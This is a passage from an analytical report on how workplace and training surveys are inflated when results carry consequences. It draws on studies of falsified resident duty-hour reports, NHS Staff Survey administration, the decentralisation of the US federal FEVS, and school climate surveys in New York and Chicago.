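Sticca and colleagues conclude that the ACGME should judge compliance by records of the hours residents work, not by an anonymous survey. This would help only if residents kept honest records, and many do not.

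### Under-reported working hours

Byrne, Loo and Giang (2015), in *Duty Hour Reporting*, asked residents at Loma Linda University's hospitals in California whether they falsified the reports of their hours. The question was part of an annual survey that residents took during mandatory training sessions, and 572 of 650 (88%) responded. Of the 549 who answered the question about falsifying, 128 (23%) said they did so at least rarely. Most of these chose "rarely", and only 20 chose "frequently" or "always". The researchers also asked for the main reason, and 124 residents gave one.

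| Main reason for a false report | Residents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The programme would be in trouble with ACGME | 51 | 41% |
| Fear of punishment | 34 | 27% |
| Other | 21 | 17% |
| Pressure from a supervisor | 9 | 7% |
| The programme would be in trouble with the administration | 9 | 7% |

Nearly half of the residents who gave a reason were protecting their programme, either from ACGME or from the administration. One wrote that they were perfectly willing to break the limits for patients but did not want "my program to be in jeopardy due to this".

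The 7% figure for residents who cited a supervisor probably understates managers' influence, because each resident could choose only one main reason, and those who feared punishment may have learned that fear from a supervisor. Together, the two groups make up about a third. Even so, direct pressure from managers seems to have been a smaller cause than residents' own worries about accreditation.

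If residents falsify their hours to protect the programme, those with the most years of training left should do it more often. At Loma Linda, junior residents falsified more often than senior ones. However, first-year residents there may have had more violations to hide because, unlike their seniors, they could not extend a shift for a single patient. In the national surgery survey, senior residents under-reported slightly more often than junior ones, 27% against 22%.

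These are false reports of hours, not false survey answers, but the ACGME survey covers the same limits, so a resident who has filed a false report has a reason to give a matching answer. The study covers only one institution. Byrne and colleagues cite earlier research in which 43% of residents reported inaccurately, and they suggest that their own figure may be lower partly because some residents did not feel comfortable reporting violations.

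At Loma Linda, 17 of the 30 general surgery residents (57%) said they falsified their hours, compared with 25% in the national surgery survey who said they had under-reported theirs. One small group from one institution cannot correct a national estimate, but its higher figure is a reason not to assume that a low response rate exaggerates misconduct.

### Watching and retaliating

Watching staff as they answer is more serious than hinting, because it removes the privacy that lets them resist a hint. If a manager gathers her team in a room and stays while they complete the form, anyone who declines must do so in front of her, even if she never reads their screens. The Loma Linda researchers used group sessions for a legitimate purpose and got a very high response rate. Employers can also legitimately set aside working time for the survey, provided that managers stay out of the room.

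In a small workplace, published results can expose individual respondents. OPM's 2019 report on the CSB, which the agency posted on its website, gives the number of people who chose each answer. Of 21 respondents, one strongly disagreed with the statement "I like the kind of work I do", and two strongly disagreed that their supervisor treated them with respect. OPM had surveyed only 25 people at the agency, so colleagues might well guess who gave those answers.

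Staff can worry about being identified even when they cannot be. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that one CSB employee wrote in the internal survey of wanting to believe the comments were anonymous but not being able to know for sure. This employee decided to take the risk, but others may have decided not to, and the comments would not show how many held back.

Retaliation after a survey affects scores mainly by making staff afraid to answer frankly next time. If a supervisor takes a disliked employee off good shifts after poor results, colleagues may conclude that frankness is dangerous, even if the supervisor had some other reason. Among the Loma Linda residents who explained their false reports, 34 named fear of punishment as the main reason, though the study did not establish whether anyone had been punished.

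This fear is a particular problem when a survey asks whether people feel safe raising concerns, as both the ACGME survey and the NHS Staff Survey do. Somebody who does not feel safe has a reason to say that she does, so a good result could come from an open workplace or, in principle, from a very frightening one.

Some staff who fear reprisal still say so in surveys. In the CSB's 2019 results, only 47% of respondents agreed that they could disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, compared with 66% across the federal government the year before. Other staff may have hidden their fear.

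### The NHS and the larger federal agencies

There is no well-known proven case of a manager coaching staff on the NHS Staff Survey. Cases could still be recorded in employment tribunal judgments, local inquiries or union files, where a dispute about a survey might be a minor part of a longer quarrel and so attract no publicity.

NHS managers have the opportunity to press staff for favourable answers. Mersey Care, an NHS trust, gives its managers key messages, a guide, and flyers on incentives and confidentiality to help them "lead meaningful conversations" and encourage participation during the survey period. This is ordinary encouragement, and there is no sign that it led to anything else. But it means managers talk to their teams about the survey while the teams are answering it, and the trust cannot easily know what else each manager says.

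The lack of a known case is some evidence against organised, explicit coaching on a large scale. If trusts had told even 1% of the 766,000 people who answered in 2025 what to say, there would be over 7,600 witnesses, and a written instruction would be easy to leak. The same lack is hardly any evidence against hints from ward managers, which leave no written record and which staff may not recognise as misconduct.

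NHS staff may also be unwilling to complain. Since 2016 the service has had Freedom to Speak Up guardians, now numbering more than 1,000, who help workers raise concerns. Yet the head of the guardian system wrote in the National Guardian's Office's *Fear and Futility* (2023) that much more needed to be done to improve the speaking-up culture in healthcare. Past experience may not be a reliable guide in any case, because two of the four scored survey measures are new to most trusts' ratings.

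The CSB case came to light in unusual circumstances. The agency was tiny, its gain was the largest in its class, and several employees had already sought legal advice over a plan to reclassify four jobs. That dispute may have given somebody a motive to complain, which helps explain why the complaint was made but also calls for some caution about it. A similar remark to one team in a department of 100,000 people would barely move the department's score and might never reach a reporter.

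The larger agencies do not all use the same survey, which makes cases harder to compare. According to Federal News Network's *4 takeaways from the 2018 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey*, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which employs about a fifth of the federal workforce, put selected federal questions into its own staff survey in 2018 and so dropped out of OPM's government-wide report. That report came out a year after the CSB employee had complained to OPM's survey team. In it, OPM discusses why scores can change without a real shift in employees' views, and gives reasons such as the economy, reorganisations and new wording, but does not list pressure from managers among them.

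The surgical residents did not complain either. They disclosed the instructions and the false answers because researchers asked them anonymously. Asking NHS staff or federal employees the same questions would provide much better evidence than counting complaints.

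## Control over who answers, when, and what is asked and published

An employer can raise its survey score without influencing anyone's answers. Even if everyone who replies does so honestly and in private, the average will be too high if many unhappy people are missing from it, or if the survey falls in an unusually good month. The employer may also be able to choose which results to publish. Most of these choices are a necessary part of running a survey, which makes abuse hard to recognise. Leaving some staff off a reminder is also less likely to draw complaints than coaching, because those staff are unlikely to notice.

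### What missing answers do to an average

A survey report gives the average among the people who answered. The average for the whole staff also includes those who did not:

whole-staff average = (share answering × mean of respondents) + (share not answering × mean of nonrespondents)

Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the nonresponse bias:

bias = share not answering × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

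In 2025, 49% of invited staff answered the NHS Staff Survey, and 51% did not. Suppose a trust has this response rate, and 60% of its respondents would recommend it as an employer but only 50% of non-respondents would. The trust would report 60%, which is about 5 points above the true figure of about 55% (0.51 × (60 − 50) ≈ 5). For comparison, the national figure fell by three points in 2025.

The response rate alone is a poor guide to the error. If only 20% of staff answer a survey but they are typical of all staff, the result has no bias. Even when 90% answer, the result is 5 points off if respondents and nonrespondents differ by 50 points.

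The 50% in the example is invented, because a survey cannot measure the opinions of people who don't answer it. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Contented staff may be more likely to answer because they expect the survey to do some good, or less likely because they have nothing to complain about. In comments on a proposed federal rule, the Partnership for Public Service (2026) reported that US agencies whose staff expected leaders to act on the survey also tended to have higher response rates. This fits the idea that disillusioned staff stay silent, but it compares whole agencies and cannot show who declined to answer within each one. OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) lists supervisors and managers among those more likely to respond. If they also think better of the workplace than the people they manage, their higher response rate raises the score.

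As with inflated answers, a bias that is the same at every trust does not change the ranking. A trust gains only if its bias grows relative to the others', and it can make this happen in several ways.

### The staff list

Leaving people off the staff list distorts the average in the same way as nonresponse. Suppose 55% of a trust's 4,000 staff are positive, and the trust omits 200 people, only 30% of whom are positive. The figure for the remaining 3,800 is 56.3%, a gain of 1.3 points. The gain is small, but readers cannot detect it from the response rate, because people who are not on the list do not count as nonrespondents.

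The NHS rules leave trusts little discretion over whom to invite. Each trust must invite all eligible staff rather than a sample. This includes everyone it directly employed on 1 September, even staff who are about to leave, on parental leave, suspended or off sick for up to a year, some of whom have obvious reasons to be critical.

However, the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2026 NHS Staff Survey Sampling Handbook* (2026) makes the trust, not the contractor, responsible for compiling the list. The contractor checks the list and sends a version without names to the Coordination Centre. The Centre can look at job titles, staff groups and grades, but warns that it cannot find every error this way. A hospital would probably face questions if it left out a whole department, but might not if it left out thirty particular nurses from among 1,500.

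Mistakes in the lists occasionally come to light, though the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre does not suggest that anyone makes them on purpose. If a trust reports an error after the survey has begun, the Centre may exclude its results from the published reports. If the error was in the previous year's list, the reports omit the trust's comparison with that year, which would disadvantage a trust whose results had improved but might benefit one whose results had got worse.

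Proper exclusions can change a score too. The survey leaves out staff of companies that a trust owns, because the trust does not employ them directly. A trust that moves its cleaners and porters into such a company therefore removes their opinions from its score, whatever its reasons for the move. People who only take shifts through a trust's staff bank have a separate survey with separate results.

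Doctors in training may work at one trust while another employs them. Their answers currently count towards the employer's score, so treating them badly may not lower the score of the hospital where they work. The 2026 survey asks these doctors where they work, and NHS England is exploring whether to reassign their results.

Most staff receive the survey by email at addresses the trust supplies, so people on the list can still miss it if their address doesn't work. NHS email accounts close after 30 days without use, which is most likely to affect people who seldom work at a computer. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre monitors how many people at each trust have never received a survey email and requires trusts to correct the problem. Suspended staff and those on long-term leave can normally receive the online survey only at a personal email address they have given the trust for work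 purposes. Otherwise, they need an invitation by post.

### The drive for responses

Each person on an NHS list who has not answered receives six reminders by email, or two by post. The Coordination Centre writes the templates and sets the minimum intervals, so contented and discontented staff get the same official reminders. But a trust can direct its own promotion of the survey at some staff more than others. Trusts can get a report each year that compares each directorate's scores with the trust average, so they know which parts of the organisation are likely to answer favourably.

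The trust in the first example can illustrate what a selective drive could do. Of 1,000 staff there, 490 answer and 294 of them are positive. Of the 510 who do not answer, 255 would be positive. The trust then persuades another 100 people to take part.

| The 100 extra respondents | Response rate | Reported score | True score | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no extra drive) | 49% | 60.0% | 54.9% | +5.1 |
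| Typical nonrespondents, 50% positive | 59% | 58.3% | 54.9% | +3.4 |
| People from contented teams, 80% positive | 59% | 63.4% | 54.9% | +8.5 |
| People from unhappy teams, 20% positive | 59% | 53.2% | 54.9% | −1.7 |

The drive in contented teams gets many of the happiest nonrespondents to answer, so only 43% of the remaining nonrespondents are positive. The gap between respondents and nonrespondents grows from 10 points to 21, while the share not answering falls only from 51% to 41%, so the bias increases.

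All three drives produce the same response rate, so an outsider who saw only that figure would think well of the trust each time. This supports the Coordination Centre's advice not to present a high response rate as a good result. The Centre also advises against pressing human resources teams to divert effort from other work just to raise the rate.

A trust could produce the worst of these results without planning to. Managers with happy teams may promote the survey enthusiastically, while those who expect criticism mention it only once. An investigator who found this pattern would have trouble showing that anyone intended it.

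Chief executives may also write to staff. The Coordination Centre thinks such messages can help if they stress how much the survey matters to management and what it can change. The message must be a link inside the official email, not an attachment or extra text at the bottom, and on paper the official letter must come first in the envelope. These conditions are about format and do not prevent a chief executive from mentioning the trust's position in the league tables.

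The rules on rewards are stricter. Only the contractor may run a prize draw, so the trust does not need to find out who has answered. Trusts may still offer group rewards, such as an incentive for departments, and the Coordination Centre suggests these as a more inclusive alternative. Group rewards protect individuals better, but a trust could offer them where it expects good scores, and rewarding a department for its response rate gives colleagues a reason to press one another to take part.

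### The date

NHS trusts have little control over when staff answer. The 2026 survey closes everywhere on 27 November and must run for at least eight weeks, so invitations have to reach staff by 5 October. The Coordination Centre recommends starting earlier, but a trust can do so only after the staff list drawn on 1 September has passed its checks, so the start can vary by only a few weeks.

The Centre gives two reasons for these rules. The first is that surveys open for only a short time get fewer answers from some groups, including ethnic minority staff, and people who do not work at a computer need more time to find one. A trust that cut the survey to a fortnight would therefore also affect who answered. The second is that results vary with the season, so those of a trust that ran the survey late would be hard to compare with the rest. The Centre does not say how large the seasonal variation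 is.

A trust can still time its own news around fixed survey dates. Its managers know well in advance that staff will be answering in October and November, so they could announce better rest rooms in September and hold back a plan to close a ward until December. A national pay award may distort the trend from one year to the next, but it should hardly alter the ranking in the league tables, because it reaches staff at every trust at about the same time.

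Redundancies could affect a score because they probably lower the mood of the remaining staff, at least for a while, and because the people dismissed no longer take part in the survey. An employer free to choose the survey date could wait until the mood had recovered and everyone it had dismissed was off the list.

A good way to measure such effects would be to invite a random half of the staff before a planned announcement and the other half after it. Comparing one year's results with the next is less reliable, because much else changes in a year. At a trust with 4,000 staff and a response rate of 49%, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a regulator would need to combine results from several trusts to detect anything smaller.

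Control over timing includes the option of holding no survey at all. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) cancelled the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey in 2025, after layoffs and budget cuts had disrupted the federal workforce. E&E News' *Trump cancels federal employee survey* reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said a "transformed workforce" needed a transformed survey, and that the agency planned to remove questions from the Biden years and resume in 2026. The law requires a survey every year, and Government Executive's *Congressional Dems demand info on revised workforce survey* (2026) described the cancellation as flouting that requirement.

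The stated reason may be sincere, and there is no proof that OPM wanted to avoid a bad result, but there is no official measure of morale from that year. The Partnership for Public Service ran its own survey, in which only 10.2% of employees said they trusted their political leaders. That figure is hard to compare with earlier official results unless the two surveys reached a similar mix of people.

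### The questions and the published results

An NHS trust must use the whole mandatory questionnaire, including any awkward questions, but it may add local ones. NHS England sets a national publication date, and a trust cannot withhold a poor overall score. A trust that receives its own results early must keep them confidential until that date.

Each trust has some control over the detail in its public report, because it decides how to divide its staff into groups, in up to two ways, such as by directorate and by site. The report hides results for any group with fewer than ten responses. The trust must choose the groups in advance and cannot change them once the survey has closed and the contractor has submitted the data. It therefore cannot redraw them to suit this year's answers, but it can use last year's results when deciding on them. Suppose that only 20% of the 40 respondents in one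 unit are positive. If the trust merges that unit with a department where 65% of 360 respondents are positive, the public report shows a single group at 60.5%. The merger would attract little attention, because the Coordination Centre advises trusts to combine small categories so that the report hides less.

Running a staff survey centrally moves control over its questions, timing and publication from the employer to the central operator, so it protects the results only as far as that operator is willing to accept bad ones. Ezell (2025), in *2025 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey and Compliance with Recent Executive Orders*, told agencies that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) would remove 13 questions on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, which it had added only in 2022. No single agency could have removed them, but OPM belongs to the administration whose treatment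 of its staff the survey measured. NHS England has a milder conflict of interest, since it owns the NHS staff survey and also oversees the trusts.

### The federal survey passes to the agencies

In July 2026 OPM stopped running the FEVS. Kupor (2026), in *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*, told agencies to run their own surveys and gave them flexibility over approach, timing and methodology. A proposed rule published that month would cut the number of required questions from 16 to 10. OPM formally ended the FEVS in November (Wagner, 2026, *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*). According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends* (2026), which relies on an association of federal employees and retirees, the final rule keeps ten core questions and requires every agency to run its own survey by the end of the year. The rule took effect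 on 30 November, according to PolicyRisk's *OPM Revives Federal Leadership and Program Surveys*.

The 2004 act required agencies to survey their own staff, and OPM's *Personnel Management In Agencies* (2005) proposed that each hold an annual survey containing a prescribed list of questions. The government-wide survey had taken most of the decisions away from the agencies whose management it measured.

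| Decision | NHS Staff Survey in 2026 | US federal agencies under the 2026 playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to invite | All eligible staff employed on 1 September | The agency sets the eligibility rules and may use a sample |
| Who collects the answers | An outside contractor | The agency, which may use its own office software |
| When to hold it | At least eight weeks, closing on 27 November | The agency chooses |
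| What to ask | The full national questionnaire, plus any local questions | Ten required questions; any others need official review |
| What to publish | One national release covering every trust | The agency decides the manner and content |

OPM's *Measure What Matters* defends the change. It argues that the central survey was expensive, that once a year was too seldom, and that results did not reach the managers closest to the work in a form they could use. It also argues that agencies would be more likely to act on surveys they own. OPM complains that the survey was being used for "vanity metrics" such as the Best Places to Work rankings, though it admits that it still displays one of these awards, from 2011, in its own lobby.

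Critics underrate part of this case. A public ranking gives an agency a reason to inflate its score, so ending the ranking could make the results more honest. But agencies must still send their results within 90 days to OPM and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, for what Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026) describes as a government-wide comparison. Agencies therefore still have some reason to inflate their scores, though less than before, and they now have far more opportunity to do so.

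Under the playbook, each agency decides and documents which staff are eligible, based on type of employment, joining date and leave status, and whether to include field offices. An agency could apparently leave out an unhappy regional office, whereas NHS trusts have no such choice.

The playbook includes safeguards against nonresponse bias. When response rates are low or differ widely between units, it calls for an analysis that compares the characteristics of respondents with those of everyone invited. This would detect a drive that had filled the survey with headquarters staff, but not one that had brought in the contented members of each grade and office, because their recorded characteristics would match those of colleagues who hadn't responded. OPM also lets agencies decide whether to weight their results by counting underrepresented groups more heavily. Agencies have to explain that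 decision to OPM, but not to the public.

Agencies may send everyone the same anonymous link, which can encourage frankness but also lets one person answer several times, much like the ballot-box stuffing Campbell predicted. The playbook acknowledges that duplicates could skew the results and suggests technical limits, such as one response per device. The NHS avoids most of this problem by giving each person a unique login.

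A unique login brings its own risk when the employer runs the survey. An NHS trust receives only summaries, but some of a federal agency's own employees may hold identifiable answers. The playbook asks only that these employees agree, verbally or in writing, not to share the answers with people who have no need to know. The Partnership for Public Service warns in *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) that staff may stay away or feel pressed to answer favourably for fear of retaliation. This is a prediction, but it is plausible because the Partnership says employees had doubts about their safety even when OPM held the data.

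The Partnership for Public Service, whose rankings OPM dismisses, is not a neutral critic, but its objections to the new questions are specific enough to judge on their merits. The required list no longer includes questions about whether employees would recommend their organisation, how satisfied they are with it or with their job, or whether they expect the survey to lead to improvements. The Partnership also points out that the new questions concern individual managers and supervisors more than the agency as a whole, which it sees as an attempt to spare the leadership.

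The list only partly supports that suspicion. It still includes a question on whether staff can report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, which is among the most awkward questions for any leadership. It also includes two questions about poor performers, which fits OPM's stated interest in whether managers hold people accountable. OPM (2016) had justified the earlier list partly by how well its questions measured what they were supposed to. Whatever the motive for the new list, an agency that uses only the ten questions will have no satisfaction figure to compare with its earlier ones.

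Agencies may restore the lost questions, but any addition must pass a Paperwork Reduction Act review, which the Partnership expects could take months. The Partnership suggests that OPM get approval for a larger set of questions from which agencies could choose. An advantage of the review is that it prevents an agency from quickly adding questions that are sure to make it look good.

According to NJTODAY.NEWS, OPM defends tailored surveys by pointing out that Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission had already dropped the government-wide survey. The Partnership for Public Service replies that Veterans Affairs and NASA followed OPM's methods more closely than the rules required because they wanted to compare themselves with other agencies. They no longer have that incentive, because there is no common survey to compare against.

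The new system is loosest on publication. Agencies must still post results on their websites, with the same exception for national security as before. But the proposed rule (its closing lines appear in the Federal Register just before OPM and MSPB's *Promoting Employee Accountability*, 2026) lets each agency determine the "specific content" of what it discloses, and the playbook repeats this. An agency therefore need not publish its response rate or methods.

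Selective publication can make an agency appear to improve when nothing has changed. Nine of the ten required questions use the same scale of agreement. Suppose that chance alone moves each of the nine results up or down from the previous year, independently and with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best three will rise by about 3 points, and the single best by about 4.5. The agency could publish only those three, and every number on its website would be correct. In practice the questions tend to move together, which would make the effect smaller.

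OPM could prevent much of this. Agencies have to send it every respondent's answers to the ten questions, along with the response rate, the eligibility rules and the survey's opening and closing dates. The Partnership has asked OPM to publish combined results across agencies. If OPM also released each agency's full figures, an agency would gain little by showing only its best results.

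## How large the inflation is

The direct way to measure score inflation is to compare a survey's average with that of an audit measure, ideally one that puts the same questions to the same people. The gap between the two has several parts:

gap = inflation + differences in who answered + differences in when and how they answered + chance

The best way to isolate the inflation would be to divide staff at random and tell only one half that a regulator will see their average score. None of the researchers below did that. Some compared two surveys that happened to share questions, and others followed a survey before and after it began to carry consequences.

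### The same ten questions from the accreditor and the hospital

In 2018 the ACGME added ten questions on wellness to its resident survey. Residents rate from 1 (never) to 5 (very often) how often in the past three weeks they have, for example, felt supported by co-workers or been eager to return to work the next day. Later that spring, Virginia Commonwealth University's health system asked its own residents the same questions in an anonymous survey meant to improve its programmes. *Threats to Reliability and Validity With Resident Wellness Surveying Efforts* (Appelbaum, Santen and colleagues, 2019) compared the results of the two surveys across 18 programmes.

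The average was 4.08 on ACGME's survey and 3.69 on the internal one, a gap of 0.39. ACGME's results were better on all ten questions and in 15 of the 18 programmes. If each programme had been equally likely to do better on either survey, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a hundred.

The paper reports the gap as a Cohen's *d* of 1.22, which is very large by the usual standards. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so it depends on whose spread the researchers use. The standard deviations here, 0.30 and 0.34, almost certainly measure variation between programmes rather than between residents, because ACGME released only programme totals and Appelbaum and colleagues averaged their own data by programme to match. Programme averages vary much less than individual residents' scores, so dividing by their standard deviation gives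 a larger *d*.

The paper gives no standard deviation for individuals. A rough estimate is 0.6 of a point, based on the scale's reliability in this study and the variation in answers at another university. That would make the effect about 0.65 standard deviations, roughly half the published figure but still substantial. The published figure is still the relevant one for rankings. If a middling programme gained 0.39 points and no other programme did, it would rise to about the 90th percentile.

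The two surveys also differed in ways that have nothing to do with accreditation.

| Difference | ACGME survey | Internal survey | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | January to April | May and June | Possibly; the study has no way to tell |
| Response rate | 96% | 73% | In part, but not all of it |
| Method | Online, wherever the resident chose | 82% on paper, mostly at a regular meeting | Possibly |
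| Answer options | 2 means "rarely"; two questions allow "not applicable" | 2 means "seldom"; no "not applicable" | Very little, since the gap appears on all ten questions |

The response rate can explain only part of the 0.39-point gap between the two surveys. Even if the 27% who skipped the internal survey had answered and scored 5 on every question, the internal average would have been about 4.05, still just short of ACGME's 4.08. If they would have scored half a point higher than those who answered, which is more believable, nonresponse accounts for 0.14 points of the gap.

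Appelbaum and colleagues think the format, method and answer options are the most likely causes. Their data give this limited support, because the answers residents gave to the internal survey on paper and online did not differ significantly. But the comparison is weak, because only 53 people answered online, mainly those who had missed the meeting. The paper discloses that one author was an ACGME employee.

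A more serious problem is that ACGME told residents, in a notice just before the wellness questions, that its Review Committees would not see the answers or use them for accreditation. A resident who read and believed this had no reason to inflate their answers, so the gap may come from something other than consequences. Alternatively, residents who had just inflated their answers to the earlier questions to protect their programme may have kept doing so, in which case the questions that did count could be more inflated than the wellness ones. The study compared only the wellness questions, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

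The internal survey's average may also have been too low. Its organisers told residents that the purpose was improvement, which gave tired residents some reason to exaggerate problems. As the paper points out, nobody knows which average was closer to the truth.

### A second comparison, with a survey on either side

Stansfield, Kenaga and Markova (2021), in *Building a Culture of Well-Being in Primary Care Resident Training Programs*, report wellness ratings from three small programmes with 52 residents at one hospital. Wayne State University, whose staff had helped to develop the wellness scale, used it in its own anonymous surveys in autumn 2017 and autumn 2018. ACGME's survey fell between the two. The average rating across the ten questions rose by 0.33 from the university's first survey to ACGME's, then fell by 0.37 in the university's second survey.

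The rise is hard to interpret because only 54% of residents answered the first survey. The fall is better evidence because 100% answered ACGME's survey and 94% answered the next one, so there was probably almost no nonresponse bias. However, senior residents graduated and new ones arrived between those two surveys, and the university was running a wellness campaign throughout. Stansfield and colleagues list both the turnover and an upward bias towards the accreditor as possible causes.

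Turnover alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. If the summer intake replaced about four in ten residents and the rest did not change their answers, the newcomers would have had to score nearly a full point lower than the people they replaced. Seasonal mood does not explain it well either. The internal survey took place in May and June at one university and in November at the other, and both times its scores were lower than those from ACGME's survey, held between winter and spring. With 52 people, though, chance could have widened or narrowed the gap by a fair amount.

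### Comparisons that found no inflation

In an earlier comparison, by contrast, residents rated their programme less favourably on the accreditor's survey wherever their answers differed significantly. Fahy and Todd (2010), in *How accurate is the accreditation council for graduate medical education resident survey?*, compared the answers of 26 general surgery residents at one institution to ACGME's 2009 survey with their answers to an in-house one. Of the fifteen questions that covered similar ground, twelve showed no significant difference. The other three concerned the time faculty spent teaching, interference from other trainees and whether rotations put education first.

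Most of ACGME's questions at the time allowed only "yes" or "no", while the in-house survey had a five-point scale. A resident who thinks the faculty usually teach enough can say so on a five-point scale, but on ACGME's form she had to choose between reporting no problem and making a complaint. Fahy and Todd attribute the difference to this, and they are probably right.

Their result makes heavy, widespread exaggeration by residents at that institution unlikely, but it provides little evidence about modest inflation. With 26 respondents, a "yes" share of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 points. In the national survey of surgical residents from the same year, 14% admitted to answering untruthfully, which would be three or four people in a group of 26.

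Brand, Rosingh and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability of residents' assessments of their postgraduate medical education learning environment*, tested whether fear of supervisors inflates scores. At two Dutch teaching hospitals, they compared the marks that 287 current trainees gave their departments with those of 170 who were leaving and had less to fear. If fear inflated scores, the current trainees should have given higher marks, but they gave 8.00 out of 10 and the leavers gave 8.07.

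This study is more precise than the surgical one. At the upper limit of its confidence interval, current trainees marked their departments 0.16 points higher than leavers did, which is under 2% of the scale. The gap at Virginia Commonwealth was about 10% of the scale. So fear of supervisors did not produce anything close to that gap in these two hospitals, unless the leavers inflated their scores by a similar amount. They may have, since they filled in the form as part of an exit interview and some may have hoped to return.

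The Dutch study does not test accreditation pressure, because both sets of marks went into the hospitals' own quality reviews. A trainee who trusted her supervisor but worried about an accreditor would have had no reason to inflate either set. Leavers gave marks 0.27 higher than current trainees in departments with more than five trainees, but 0.06 lower in smaller departments, where people are easier to identify. Brand and colleagues describe the pattern as the opposite of what fear would produce, yet in their tables current trainees seem relatively kinder where anonymity is weakest. The difference came entirely from one of the three areas they asked about, so it could easily be chance.

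### Checking reports against a record

Reported working hours can be audited without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations*, Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019) used a Philadelphia children's hospital's computer log to work out when trainees had started and finished their shifts, then compared those times with the hours trainees had reported over 603 four-week blocks.

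In 37% of the blocks, the log showed more violations of the limits than the trainee had reported, and in 18% it showed fewer. Random mistakes should make the two figures about equal, so the 19-point gap is a rough measure of how far the reports are biased in the programme's favour. On average, trainees left out a little under half a violation per block.

Not all of this is dishonest. Shifts that ran over the maximum length typically did so by about 36 minutes, and someone who enters her scheduled finishing time from habit will miss many violations of that size. On the other hand, the log misses work done away from a hospital computer, and the researchers had to exclude another 168 blocks in which trainees had reported nothing. The trainees' reports do understate violations, but it is unclear how much of this is deliberate. The residents at Loma Linda who admitted falsifying their hours suggest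 that at least some of the understatement is intentional.

### Schools whose surveys began to count

American school districts that added staff surveys to their school ratings provide the closest thing to a before-and-after experiment. New York City began grading its schools from A to F in autumn 2007. Surveys of teachers, parents and older pupils made up 10% of the grade, and the city soon announced that it would close several schools that had received an F.

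*Irreconcilable Differences*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Eduwonkette (2008), subtracts the change in pupils' answers between 2007 and 2008 from the change in teachers' answers at the same high schools. Teachers knew a bad grade could harm their school, and pupils presumably cared less. Teachers and pupils reported about the same improvement in safety at A schools, but teachers reported far more improvement than pupils did at F schools. The post shows these differences in graphs without giving figures.

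This pattern is what a shared stake would produce, but part of it may be regression to the mean. The 2007 survey helped determine the first grades, so schools where teachers happened to be in a poor mood that spring were more likely to get a low one, and their teachers' scores would tend to recover anyway. Pupils' scores would recover less, because each school has many more pupils than teachers and their average is steadier. Teachers may also notice a principal's efforts sooner than pupils do.

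Two studies by economists avoid the rebound problem by comparing schools just below a grade boundary with schools just above it, which should be alike in everything except the grade. Rockoff and Turner found in *Short Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality* that parents' opinions of elementary and middle schools rose significantly after the school received a D or an F. In the paper's 2008 version, they warned that response rates had also changed, so different parents may have been answering.

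Dizon-Ross (2018), in *How Does School Accountability Affect Teachers?*, used the same boundaries to study teachers. Those at schools just below the C/D and D/F cut-offs rated their principals' leadership higher at the end of the year, though the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level). Dizon-Ross reads this as real improvement by principals under pressure, and the turnover results support her reading. Teacher turnover was three percentage points lower at the schools with the lower grade, a drop of about a fifth from its normal level. Teachers may overrate a bad principal to protect their school, but they are less likely to stay and work for one.

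Maths results also rose within a few months at the schools with low grades, which is further evidence of real improvement, though pupils there reported less group work and fewer hands-on activities, so teachers may have been preparing them for the test. Survey scores may also have been inflated. Teachers' praise rose only near the bottom grades, where closure was a threat, but real improvement and inflation would both produce that pattern. Some principals seem to have tried to inflate scores. The Washington Times (2013) reported that city investigators were looking into 21 suspected cases of misconduct on the survey.

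Chicago's schools had used a survey of teachers and pupils called 5Essentials since the 1990s, and for years only principals saw their school's results. The district made the results public in the early 2010s, and in 2014 it began to count them for 5% to 10% of each school's rating. The researchers who run the survey had worried about pressure. But response rates rose after the results became public, with no increase in unusual patterns of answers, according to *Adopting School Climate Surveys Under ESSA* (Sebring, Allensworth and McDaniel, 2017).

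Hart, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting School Improvement*, later tested whether the survey still predicted school results, using data from 2011 to 2018 on more than 700 schools. All 22 of the survey's measures were associated with later or simultaneous improvement in at least one result, such as attendance, grades or test scores. The researchers argue that these links would have weakened if teachers had been exaggerating.

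This is good evidence that the survey did not become worthless, and a reason to be cautious about assuming that consequences ruin a survey. But it is quite an insensitive test for inflation. If every school's score rises by the same amount, the correlations between scores and outcomes do not weaken at all. If inflation varies between schools at random, with a spread half as large as that of the genuine differences, the correlation between the score and any outcome falls by only about 11%, which would be very hard to spot. The study also pooled the years before and after 2014.

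Interviews with staff at six Chicago schools with middling results were less reassuring (Davis, Shyjka and colleagues, 2021, *5Essentials Survey in CPS*). Nearly a quarter of the teachers suggested that the publicity and the link to ratings had influenced how they thought about the survey or took part in it. Several were reluctant to criticise their school even where they saw room for improvement. More than half of the schools ran "mock surveys", partly to find and address complaints before the real one. WTTW News reported that a principal at another school had emailed her teachers telling them to avoid neutral answers because these hurt the score.

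If that quarter of teachers had raised every answer by one step on the scale, the average would have risen by a quarter of a step. This is an upper figure for the group, since some of them may have hesitated without raising their answers. Six schools also cannot represent a district of more than 500. Administrators at all six complained that some staff used the survey to attack them, which would lower scores.

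### Ratings that decide someone's pay

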